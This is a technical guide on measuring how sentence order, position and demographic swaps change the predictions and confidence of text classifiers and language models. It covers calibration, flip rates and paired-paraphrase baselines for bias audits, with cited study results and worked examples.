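The researchers also moved relevant passages to ten positions and measured how similar each document's vector was to the query's vector. Five of the eight models matched their training closely. GPT-2, however, kept its earlier tendency to give late passages the highest similarity, even after training on early ones, although its search rankings followed the training data.

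A model's learned preference for certain positions can go unnoticed when the test data has the same position bias as the training data. On FEVER, a benchmark whose evidence mostly comes early, models trained on early evidence averaged 0.491, while those trained on evenly spread evidence averaged 0.357. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the evenly trained models did better, scoring 0.393 against 0.351. Good accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust to changes in position.

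To run the equivalent experiment on a text classifier, the developer marks the decisive sentence in each training text and builds four versions of the training set, with those sentences placed early, in the middle, late, or evenly across all positions. The developer then trains the same model on each version, preferably several times, and repeats the sweep. If the strongest position changes with where the decisive sentences were placed in training, the preference comes at least partly from the data. A tester who can only send texts to a company's model can't run this experiment.

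### Labels for individual words

Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023), in *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification*, studied models that label each word, for example as the name of a person or organisation. In CoNLL03, one of their datasets, 80% of the training texts had 25 words or fewer, and more than half of the people's names were among the first five words. The models therefore trained on few examples of words in later positions.

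The researchers tested later positions by repeating each test sentence up to ten times in a row and scoring each copy separately. Average losses ranged from 3% to 9%, but individual results varied widely. The table shows F1 out of 100 on CoNLL03.

| Model | Original sentence | Tenth copy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7 | 88.4 |
| ELECTRA | 91.0 | 83.9 |
| RoFormer | 85.3 | 81.4 |
| BLOOM | 75.2 | 68.8 |
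| GPT-2 | 79.2 | 43.3 |

Repetition keeps a sentence's wording intact and avoids unrelated neighbours, but ten copies of the same sentence make a strange text. GPT-2 and BLOOM work from left to right, so by the tenth copy they have already processed the sentence nine times. Part of GPT-2's collapse may therefore come from the repetition rather than the position. The losses suggest that short training texts can leave later positions undertrained, but because both models are old, they are not a good estimate of how much current classifiers would lose.

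### How the architecture favours some positions

Some position effects may come from how a model passes information between tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues developed their theory for left-to-right transformers. It calculates how much each input token influences the last position, where the model predicts the next token or, in a classification prompt, the label.

In each layer, a token's new vector combines its old vector, which a residual connection carries forward, with a weighted average of the vectors it attends to. Let A_t be the table of attention weights in layer t, let I be the table that leaves every token unchanged, and let λ_t be the share that comes from attention. The mixing in that layer is

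R_t = (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t A_t

Multiplying the tables for all T layers, R_T … R_1, gives the total mixing. The last row of the result shows how much each input token influences the last position. Three parts of the architecture pull this influence in different directions:

1. **Causal masking** lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can reach the last position directly or through any token in between, while later tokens have fewer routes. Each extra layer therefore shifts influence towards the beginning.
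2. **Residual connections** let each token keep part of its own vector. The stronger they are, the more influence stays with recent tokens.
3. **Position encoding** can favour nearby tokens. A method called ALiBi, for example, lowers the attention score in proportion to distance, which also shifts influence towards the end.

A hypothetical model with three tokens and three layers shows how masking, residual connections and position encoding combine. The first row uses only masking, and each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The next row adds residual connections, with attention supplying only 20% of each new vector. The last row also adds a position encoding that halves the attention weight with each position further back.

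| Parts included | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Masking and residual connections | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

With masking and residual connections, both ends have more influence than the middle. With this position encoding as well, influence simply rises towards the end. The theory therefore predicts different patterns for different models, depending on how strong each part is.

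The results on masking and residual connections assume that earlier tokens direct at least as much of their attention to the beginning of the text as later tokens do. In the models the researchers checked, at most 0.42% of comparisons violated this assumption. The result on position encoding makes the same assumption about attention before the encoding is added. The theory leaves out the layers that process each token separately, and it describes averages over many texts. It doesn't apply to BERT, which has no causal mask.

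Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the theory's predictions with measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. The average distance between the two was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a version without residual connections. When they strengthened or weakened attention in six models, the influence of early and late tokens moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

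Influence on the next token differs from accuracy on a task, and the researchers leave the link between them to future work. The harmful-sentence study suggests the link may be weak. The measured profiles often showed extra influence at both ends of the text, but Llama 3 was worst at detecting harmful sentences when they were in the last third. The first tokens of a classification prompt also usually belong to the instructions, so the opening of the classified text may not have the advantage of coming first.

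### Separating architecture from training

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position contributed to four models' next-word predictions, moving a ten-word window through texts so that the same words occupied every position. Recent words mattered more in deeper layers, and the patterns were nearly identical for scrambled text, with correlations above 0.99. This rules out the meaning of the text as the cause, but the patterns could still come from the architecture or from what the models learned in pretraining.

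A better diagnostic is to train several architectures on the same evenly spread data and measure the position effect that remains. When Yu and colleagues did this, the PSI on SQuAD was 0.07 to 0.14, compared with 0.33 to 0.59 under each model's worst training condition. The remaining effect could come from the architecture, pretraining or differences in question difficulty, so it only roughly indicates how much the architecture contributes.

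The researchers also removed BERT's position signal by setting its position vectors to zero before fine-tuning. When trained on late answers, the model with the signal scored an average of 0.048 higher with each step towards later answers, across six position ranges. Without the signal, the change was about zero, although the model could still find documents. BERT therefore needed position vectors to learn a preference, whose direction depended on the training data. A left-to-right model with no position encoding still learned a preference, probably because causal masking also conveys order.

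### Neighbouring sentences

Moving a sentence also changes the text around it. In an example from Ben Amor and colleagues, BERT correctly labelled "Bitar" as a person when its sentence stood alone, but as an organisation when another sentence came before it. Either the later position or the added sentence could have caused the error. *Exploring Cross-sentence Contexts for Named Entity Recognition with BERT* (2020) describes a similar difficulty, in which placing the same sentence at different points in BERT's input also changed the amount of text on each side of it.

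The tester can separate the two by keeping the sentence in one place and changing its neighbours. In the job application, D could stay third while the other four sentences take all 24 possible orders. Those sentences have position effects too, so the tester uses the sweeps to allow for them, adding up the effects of each sentence's position, as in the calculation that gave 0.42, and comparing this prediction with the actual score. If the prediction is consistently wrong when two particular sentences are adjacent, their relation probably matters.

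A simpler test is to insert a neutral sentence between the two neighbouring sentences. If their effect on each other disappears, it probably depended on their being adjacent, though the extra sentence also shifts everything after it. Some of these effects are legitimate. For example, moving "It smells of gas" away from the sentence about the boiler can change what "it" refers to, so the tester should check that the reordering preserved the meaning before looking for a fault in the model.

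### When attribution scores mislead

Attribution methods score each word's influence on a prediction. These methods can have position biases of their own, so a quick average of their scores by position may not reliably replace a sweep.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) tested six explanation methods on BERT and ModernBERT. In one experiment, each text was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas with a random label, so there was nothing to learn. An unbiased method should pick each position as the most important equally often. The paper measured the distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. Vanilla Gradient scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first position. LIME, which alters the input and measures the effect, scored 0.23 and 0.07.

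The bias varied. On random sequences with no repeated punctuation marks, Vanilla Gradient's distance with ModernBERT was only 0.05. Some of the bias may come from the models, but the methods gave different results for the same model, so at least part of it must come from the methods.

Kamp and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise statements about cause and effect. Each input contained three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the researchers used all six orders of each set. Both classifiers were nearly perfect. Since every sentence appeared equally often in each position, the most important word should have been in each position about a third of the time. For BERT, the methods picked a word in the last sentence slightly more often.

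This also matters for the evidence on architecture, because Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence mainly with gradients, an approach closely related to Vanilla Gradient. They also checked their results by blanking out tokens, which makes the agreement with their theory less likely to be an artefact of the method. A tester who uses attribution scores can run a similar check by deleting the highest-scoring sentence at several positions and recording how much the classifier's output changes.

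## Checking how confident the changed predictions are

Two classifiers can change their predictions on the same share of reordered texts but carry very different risks, depending on how confident the changed predictions are. Suppose the employer's classifier scores two more invented applications, each in two sentence orders, with the threshold at 0.50.

| Application | Original order | New order | Change in logit |
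|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 0.52, shortlist | 0.48, reject | −0.16 |
| Reversed | 0.96, shortlist | 0.07, reject | −5.76 |

If an employer has a person review every application that scores between 0.40 and 0.60, the borderline application would be reviewed in either sentence order. The reversed application would not be reviewed in either order, because the classifier shortlists it with a confidence of 0.96 in one and rejects it with a confidence of 0.93 in the other. The review range would have to extend down to 0.07 to include the rejection, and a range that wide could cover most applications.

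Raising the threshold to 0.70 has the same weakness. Both orders of the borderline application now lead to rejection, so its decision no longer flips, but the decision on the reversed application still does. The higher threshold also creates new borderline cases, such as an application that scores 0.72 in one order and 0.68 in another.

Some changed predictions have high confidence in only one of the two orders. If an application scores 0.96 in one order and 0.45 in another, a person reviews it only if the applicant happened to use the order that scores 0.45.

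### Calibration within each order

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among the predictions it makes with confidence c, a share c should be correct:

P(label is correct | confidence = c) = c

To measure how far a classifier falls short of this, testers usually group its predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

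Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total number of predictions.

Calibration describes averages over many texts, so it does not guarantee consistent labels for each text. In an invented example, a classifier labels 100 applications twice, with the sentences in a different order each time, and its confidence is always 0.90.

| Number of applications | Label in order 1 | Label in order 2 |
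|---|---|---|
| 80 | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | right |
| 10 | right | wrong |

In each order, 90 of the 100 labels are right, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated both times. Yet 20 applicants get contradictory labels in the two orders, each with a confidence of 0.90. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy, would not help, because 0.90 is already correct on average. However, it can greatly reduce average overconfidence. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, used it to cut a small language model's calibration error from 0.181 to 0.032.

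Calibration limits how many predictions can reverse with high confidence. When there are only two labels, a prediction that reverses must be wrong in one of the two orders. A classifier that is calibrated in both orders is wrong on at most 10% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.90 or more in each order, so at most 20% of texts can reverse with that confidence in both. At 0.96, the limit is 8%. If a tester finds substantially more reversals, the classifier is overconfident in at least one order.

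A model can also be well calibrated in one order and poorly calibrated in another. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open language models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web document supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Swapping the documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. With the correct document first, the models averaged 82.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.084, measured from their probabilities for "yes" and "no". With the misleading document first, accuracy fell to 71.4% and calibration error doubled to 0.168. One model, Meditron3-8B, also became less accurate, but its calibration error fell from 0.048 to 0.022.

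Han and colleagues also tested what happens when a model answers only the questions it is most confident about. With the misleading document first, keeping the most confident quarter of answers raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 points, to roughly 81%. Adding a detector for confidently wrong answers raised accuracy by another 14.4 points, but the detector had been trained on questions with the misleading document first. A version trained on other arrangements of the evidence was worse than confidence alone at identifying wrong answers.

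Small edits to the wording can have a similar effect. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested language models on French questions with surface changes. When Qwen3-14B's confidence was between 40% and 50%, it answered 50.9% of the original questions correctly but only 33.6% of the heavily edited ones, although its average confidence was about 46% in both cases. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) found that the stability of a model's confidence across equivalent wordings was largely independent of existing measures of confidence quality.

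### Evidence of high confidence

No published study appears to have moved whole sentences within a text and reported how confident the classifier was in the labels that changed. The available evidence comes from studies that moved words, answer options or passages, or that changed the wording or the model.

In the earliest of these studies, *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested BERT and two similar encoders on six two-label tasks. They shuffled the words of one sentence in each input, using only inputs that the classifiers had originally labelled correctly. Mean confidence ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 across the tasks before shuffling and from 0.80 to 0.96 after. But these averages include every prediction, and on five of the tasks, 76% to 89% of the labels had not changed. High average confidence on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that the changed predictions were confident.

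The sixth task, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, is more informative because about 49% of the labels changed. Mean confidence after shuffling was 0.95, so confidence in the changed labels must have averaged at least about 0.89, even if the classifiers were completely certain of every unchanged label. These confident changes were also correct, though, because a scrambled sentence is usually unacceptable.

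In *ShufText*, Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with four types of network on film reviews and short questions. After they shuffled the words, the median probability of the predicted label was above 0.85 in most cases, although it fell considerably for ULMFiT. These medians include both changed and unchanged labels. BERT kept its label for 83% of the reviews and 67% of the questions. The researchers then retrained the networks with an extra label for shuffled text. BERT recognised 98% of the shuffled reviews and 95% of the shuffled questions, but it still tended to give its few mistakes high probabilities.

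Neither study shows how confident a classifier would be after sentence reordering, because reordering leaves every sentence intact, while shuffling words destroys a sentence's grammar.

*The Lou Dataset* (2024) tested German text classifiers on texts reworded in gender-fair language. The classifiers' average certainty was 90.6% when the label changed and 95.7% when it did not. An employer who reviewed only scores close to 0.50 would therefore have missed many of the changed labels.

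Language models can also state high confidence in answers that depend on order. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a test that shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions. When the model's most common answer changed with the order, its average stated confidence was 0.85, but its accuracy was about 44%. Training the model to state more accurate confidence lowered the average to 0.51 or 0.62, depending on the method.

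### How Facet-Probe compares confidence with flips

In their Facet-Probe audit, Paruchuri and colleagues compared stated confidence with flip rates for seven models on difficult medical questions. Each model received three passages of evidence, one per turn, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1 after each. It gave its final answer in a fourth turn. The researchers then calculated

gap = flip rate across orderings − (1 − confidence after the third passage)

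For example, a hypothetical model that flipped on 40% of questions and stated an average confidence of 0.85 would have a gap of 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points. The actual gaps ranged from 8.8 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.1 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.57.

The gaps show that stated confidence is a poor guide to how often answers change, but they don't measure miscalibration. One minus the confidence is the model's estimate of the chance that a single answer is wrong, while the flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes at least once across six orderings. As explained earlier, a model can flip on up to six times as many questions as it gets wrong in an average ordering. A perfectly calibrated model with an average confidence of 0.87 could therefore flip on as many as 78% of questions, a gap of 65 points.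 This extreme case would require every question that flips to be wrong in exactly one ordering, but some gap is likely even for a calibrated model.

Random variation may explain part of the difference between these two models' gaps, since three identical calls to ChatGPT 5.4-mini disagreed 31.0% of the time, about five times as often as identical calls to Claude Opus 4.7.

### Evidence that uncertain predictions change more

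Other studies find that confidence is a good guide to which predictions will change. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten language models with 50 quantized versions of them. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, so the model changes slightly while the input and its order stay the same. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. The table shows how often the chosen answer changed in three of the tests.

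| Task | High uncertainty | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising stereotypes and toxic text | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognising toxic comments | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Ambiguous questions about social groups | 21% | 12% | 6% |

The researchers measured uncertainty with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all K answers are equally likely:

H = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log K

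Predictions were classed as high uncertainty if their entropy was above 0.66, and as low uncertainty if it was 0.33 or less. With two labels, these limits correspond to confidences of about 0.83 and 0.94. The high-uncertainty group therefore included predictions with a confidence of 0.80, which many employers would not send for review.

Hua and colleagues also retrained one small model to be either more or less certain before quantizing it. Quantization changed more answers when the model had been made less certain. This suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes, although the retraining may have altered the model in other ways.

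Reordering answer options produces a similar pattern. *Maya a1* divided 951 questions into thirds by the decision model's average confidence across the orderings. The flip rate was 54% in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. Even among the most confident fifth of questions, 2.6% flipped. The model was right 41.6% of the time on questions whose answers flipped and 78.6% of the time on the rest.

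### How both findings can hold

Most changed predictions may be confident ones even if uncertain predictions are much more likely to change, because a classifier may make far more confident predictions than uncertain ones. In a hypothetical example, a classifier is confident about 900 texts and uncertain about 100, and reordering changes 2% of the confident labels and 15% of the uncertain ones. An uncertain label is 7.5 times as likely to change, but 18 of the 33 changed labels come from the confident group.

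*Maya a1* provides a real but milder example. After the researchers retrained the decision model, 761 of the 951 questions had confidences that would have put them in the original model's top third. In the lowest confidence range, 14 of the 19 questions flipped (74%). The middle range had a flip rate of only 29% but produced 49 of the 68 flips, and the top range produced the other five. Reviewing only the least confident questions would therefore have missed most of the flips.

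A model's confidence can also rank its predictions well while being too high overall. If its stated confidence is 0.95 for stable answers and 0.85 for answers that depend on order, the confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but a reviewer who checks only answers below 0.60 would miss every unstable one. Hua and colleagues compared groups of predictions within each test, whereas Facet-Probe compared the overall level of stated confidence with a flip rate.

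The size of the disturbance matters too. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of how server conditions affect text classifiers, gives a simple rule. Let m be the difference between the probabilities of the top two labels, and let δ be the largest change in any label's probability. The top label can lose at most δ and the runner-up can gain at most δ, so a label can change only if

m ≤ 2δ

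The borderline application had a margin of 0.04, so a change of 0.02 was enough to tie its two labels. The reversed application had a margin of 0.92 and needed a change of at least 0.46. Small changes in probability, such as those usually caused by quantization to eight bits, can therefore change only labels that were nearly tied. Reordering sentences could change probabilities much more, particularly if it changes which sentences the software cuts off.

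However, a prediction with a wide margin can still have an unstable score. The largest change in probability in the server study, 0.567, occurred among the predictions with the widest margins, where no labels changed.

### Checking a particular classifier

Published results don't establish how confident classifiers are in predictions that change when sentences are reordered, so testers need to measure this for their own classifier. The scores from an ordinary reordering test are enough to start with.

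A useful plot shows the flip rate against the classifier's confidence on the text in its original order, in bins such as 0.5–0.6 and 0.9–1.0. It should use the original confidence because a review rule would use that in practice, and the average across orderings, which *Maya a1* used, is available only after the reordering test. Each bin should also show the number of texts and flips, since a large bin with a low flip rate can still contain most of the flips. For a language model, each bin also needs its own same-input control.

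The tester should then count the texts whose labels reverse with confidence above 0.9 in both predictions. With two labels, these texts score above 0.9 in one order and below 0.1 in another, so the count is the same for any decision threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. Like the any-flip rate, the count can rise but not fall as the tester tries more orderings. Each of these texts is worth reading, because a confident reversal may be correct if the new order changed the meaning. If the tester finds none in 300 texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

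If the tester knows the correct labels, the remaining question is whether disagreement between orders identifies errors better than the confidence from a single order does. A suitable measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Let ŷ be the label in the original order and p′ the probabilities in a new order. The warning score that worked best for Khan and T was

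d = 1 − p′(ŷ)

The job application from the earlier sections scored 0.44 in the order D E C B A, where d is 0.56. It scored 0.77 in the order B A C E D, where d is 0.23 even though the label stayed the same.

Khan and T tested two small language models on 8,398 multiple-choice questions, moving each answer option by one place. They used half the questions to develop their methods and the other half to calculate these AUROC figures.

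| Warning score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the original order | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Whether the answer flipped | 0.657 | 0.705 |
| d | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Confidence and disagreement combined | 0.742 | 0.815 |

Recording only whether the answer flipped worked less well than entropy, probably because it ignores how far the probabilities moved. The graded score, d, was better than entropy for both models. It was also useful where a confidence filter is weakest, on the third of questions where the smaller model was most confident. The model got 29.5% of these questions wrong, and d had an AUROC of 0.755 on them, compared with 0.673 for entropy.

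These models were very small, and the test moved options rather than sentences, so the advantage might not hold for a text classifier. The score also requires a second run of the model. When Khan and T used the warning scores to decide which questions to pass to the larger model, entropy gave better results for the same total amount of computation.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested a simpler screen on two Gemini models. They asked a model each question twice and set aside any question that got two different answers. On most of the text tests, this screen caught 47% to 80% of the questions whose answers changed across six orderings. Accuracy was 64.8% on the four-fifths of questions that remained, compared with 62.9% on all questions.

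Disagreement between orders cannot reveal an error that a model repeats in every order. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, for one group of questions, models gave the same wrong answer in every order. Accuracy on that group was 4% to 7%, but average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89.

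## Testing a demographic effect against harmless edits

An audit for bias usually works much like a test for order sensitivity, except that the tester swaps a demographic cue, such as a name or pronoun. But classifiers change their predictions after many kinds of edit, so a change after a name swap may have nothing to do with the group. To find out, the tester can compare how often predictions change after the swap with how often they change after harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that leave the group unchanged.

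### Name and pronoun swaps

The design comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment in which employers received résumés identical except for the name, and White-sounding names led to more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Language models make such experiments far cheaper, and one audit of hiring and salary recommendations used 750,000 prompts.

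Garg and colleagues turned the idea into a definition for text classifiers. A classifier f is counterfactually fair if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every permitted swap x′ of every text x

This condition has the same form as order invariance, except that it uses a swap instead of a reordering and allows scores to differ by up to ε. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they averaged the absolute difference in score between a text and each of its swapped versions. For example, if an application scores 0.81 with its original name and 0.77 and 0.79 with two others (invented scores), the average gap is 0.03.

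Here too, the test should use only permitted swaps, because some swaps should change the label. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so a toxicity classifier should not score them equally. Garg and colleagues expected such cases to be rarer among comments that people had labelled non-toxic, so they analysed those comments separately.

Swaps can also produce implausible text. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, added attributes to existing test sentences and rejected results like "child female employee". Experts approved 93.5% of a sample of the sentences that had passed an automated check.

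### A gender swap and a paraphrase

Even a valid swap is an edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters using 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset. Each question described a patient and asked for a diagnosis, and the researchers had removed questions where gender was clinically relevant.

The researchers made two new versions of each question. In one, they swapped every gendered term, such as "he" and "she". In the other, they left gender unchanged and had a language model paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence. They then counted how often two models based on DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers.

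| Model | Gender swap | Paraphrase | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

On the smaller model, the gender swap changed about 137 answers and the paraphrase changed about 130. Without the paraphrase for comparison, a tester might have reported substantial gender bias. The larger model was less sensitive to both edits, and its gender swap did change significantly more answers than the paraphrase, though only by 1.4 percentage points.

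Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens the model receives and how typical the sentence is of its training text, so any of these changes could cause a flip in the prediction. In causal inference, this makes the swap a compound treatment.

### Matching the paraphrase to the swap

A demographic edit should be compared with a paraphrase that changes about the same amount of text. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in descriptions of patients, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60% of the tokens, it changed 14%. Comparing a one-word demographic swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the swap look more harmless than it is.

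Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the share of tokens that the demographic swap changes in a text.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original text so that it changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
3. Run the classifier on the original, the swapped text and the paraphrase.
4. Compare the two changes in output, text by text.

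In one 58-token question about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token. The matched paraphrase also changed one token, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

For classifiers that return probabilities, the comparison uses Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let p_i be the classifier's probabilities for text i, s_i its probabilities after the swap, and r_i its probabilities after the paraphrase. Then

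D_i = JSD(p_i, s_i) − JSD(p_i, r_i)

A paired t-test checks whether the average of D_i is above zero. If m is that average, sd is the standard deviation of D_i, and N is the number of texts, the test statistic is

t = m / (sd / √N)

Pairing is useful because some texts are so close to a threshold that almost any edit changes their classification. Both divergences will be large for such a text, and subtracting one from the other removes much of this shared instability.

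Flip rates need a different test because each edit has only one flip rate for the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues used the bootstrap, keeping each text's swap and paraphrase results together. The p-value is the share of resampled datasets in which the swap does not flip more labels than the paraphrase. In their simulations, divergence was much better than flip rates at detecting moderate effects.

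Neither test reveals the direction of the change. For that, Yang and colleagues used a regression:

Δ_i = β d_i + error

Here Δ_i is the logit of the swapped text minus the logit of its paraphrase, and d_i is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. With equal numbers of each, the estimate of β is half the difference between the two average changes. For example, if swaps to female lower the logit by an average of 0.6 and swaps to male raise it by 0.4 (invented figures), the estimate is −0.5. The remaining −0.1 is a general effect of editing, which lowers the score in both directions and so cancels out of the difference.

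### Earlier audits re-analysed

Yang and colleagues applied these tests to several datasets that auditors use.

| Dataset | Edits | Models | Result against matched paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb | gender and writing style | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 5 of 120 tests significant, none for gender |
| DiscrimEval | gender, race and age | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0 of 14 contrasts significant |
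| Bias-in-Bios | gender | Qwen3 8B and 32B | clear gender effect of about −0.5 in the logit |

The MedPerturb dataset pairs descriptions of patients with yes-or-no questions about their care. Researchers had previously used it to argue that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced clinicians. Yang and colleagues tested four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. They ran 120 tests, covering each edit with three questions, five measures and two models. Five results were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

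The re-analysis had only 100 patients, so it could easily have missed a small gender effect. The smaller model also answered yes to 99% of the questions about tests and referrals, so some measures had almost no chance of detecting an effect. To check the method, the researchers swapped gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did. This shows that the method can detect a very strong effect, but it is little evidence that it can detect a weak one.

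DiscrimEval contains 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. The researchers compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles that differed in gender, race or age. Some raw differences were large. Changing the race to Black raised the larger model's logit for "yes" by an average of 1.00. Yet none of the 14 profiles changed the output significantly more than a matched paraphrase did.

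The DiscrimEval result is weaker evidence against a demographic effect than it appears, because all the tests measured only the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose that changing the race raises the logit by 1 in every scenario, while paraphrasing raises it by 1 in half of them and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The changes are the same size in both cases, so a test of size might find no difference, even though only the race change always raises the logit. The researchers did not run their directional regression on DiscrimEval. The MedPerturb tests have the same limitation.

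A directional test can detect an effect that a count of label flips misses, as the Bias-in-Bios results show. The models classified short biographies as describing either a professor or a nurse. Across 4,472 biographies, changing the person's gender to female lowered the logit for "professor" by about 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one. This would reduce a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%. However, most logits were far from zero, with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so the shift rarely changed the label. The gender swap changed the label less than one percentage point more often than the paraphrase did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flips were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the regression still found a clear effect of −0.55.

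Yang and colleagues also repeated an older audit, Q-Pain, on GPT-2 Large, a much weaker model than current ones. They compared how likely the model was to refuse pain medication to patients of different races and genders. Five of the 28 comparisons between groups were significant, and in four of those five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on race as the explanation, although both effects could be real.

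### Why repeated runs are not enough

A same-input control can rule out flips due to random variation, but it can't show how a model responds to a different text. Yang and colleagues compared same-input and harmless-edit controls on MedPerturb. They ran each original and edited prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and tested whether each edit changed the answers more than repetition did.

In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than random variation could explain. But 12 of those effects, including two from swapping gender in the 70-billion-parameter model, were not significant when compared with matched paraphrases. A tester who used only repeated runs might have reported those two as gender bias.

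The choice of baseline may not explain all 12 losses. The repeated-run test used ten sampled answers per prompt, while the paraphrase tests used token probabilities or a majority of three answers. The paraphrase tests were also stricter, because the edit had to change the output more than another edit did, not just have some effect. The researchers did not separate these explanations. The two controls measure different things, and an audit of a language model needs both.

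### Sentence reordering as a harmless edit

What follows adapts Yang and colleagues' method by using sentence reordering as a baseline, which they did not do. Unlike paraphrasing, reordering keeps every sentence intact, so it can't introduce a badly chosen word. A tester who has already run an order-sensitivity test can also reuse the results.

The difficulty is matching the size of the edit. A name swap might change 2 tokens in a 60-token application, or about 3%. Exchanging two adjacent ten-token sentences can change the token at up to 20 positions, or 33%, even though no word has been added or removed. A full shuffle can move every sentence. If the classifier is sensitive to order, comparing a name swap with a full shuffle can hide real bias, as in this invented audit of 1,000 applications:

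| Edit | Labels flipped |
|---|---|
| Name swap | 30 |
| Matched paraphrase | 12 |
| Exchange of two adjacent sentences | 18 |
| Full shuffle | 110 |

The name swap flips 2.5 times as many labels as a paraphrase of the same size, though it looks minor compared with the full shuffle.

Reordering can also be too weak a baseline. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared two groups of edits to questions for language models. The first group was paraphrases and synonyms, and the second was reordering, format changes and irrelevant added sentences. After they matched the groups for the number of characters changed, paraphrases and synonyms altered the final answer about 20 percentage points more often. The gap was 11 points when they excluded Qwen models. The tasks were question answering, and the result doesn't isolate reordering from the other two edits in its group, but it suggests that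 matching edits by size doesn't make them equivalent.

The best approach is probably to make small changes in sentence order and report their effects beside those of matched paraphrases. The tester can exchange one pair of adjacent sentences, or blocks of dependent sentences, in each text. The sentence that contains the name should stay where it is, because moving it would change the position of the demographic signal. The tester should choose the moves before running the classifier and make the same number of edits of each type, since more attempts would find more prediction flips. If the name swap has a larger effect than the reordering but not than the paraphrase, the tester should report both results.

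All the edits should also be applied to the same texts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, an apparent racial difference of 0.32 rating points under a reworded prompt shrank to 0.01 after the researchers accounted for differences between the applications each group had received.

### Equal flip rates in an invented audit

Two edits can flip the same number of labels and have very different consequences for a group. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 job applications and makes two versions of each, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B. The classifier gives the two versions different labels in 80 cases. The tester then exchanges two adjacent sentences in each application without changing the name, and this also flips 80 labels. (The applications, groups and results are invented.)

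| Edit | Flips | One direction | Other direction | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 80 | 65 reject only the group B version | 15 reject only the group A version | 5.6 |
| Reordering | 80 | 41 change from shortlist to reject | 39 change from reject to shortlist | 0.2 |

If the flips had no preferred direction, each would be like the toss of a fair coin. Let b be the number of flips in one direction and c the number in the other. Then

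z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For the name swap, this is 50 / √80, or about 5.6. A fair coin would almost never produce a split as uneven as 65 to 15. For the reordering, it is 2 / √80, or about 0.2, which is consistent with chance. This calculation is a form of McNemar's test.

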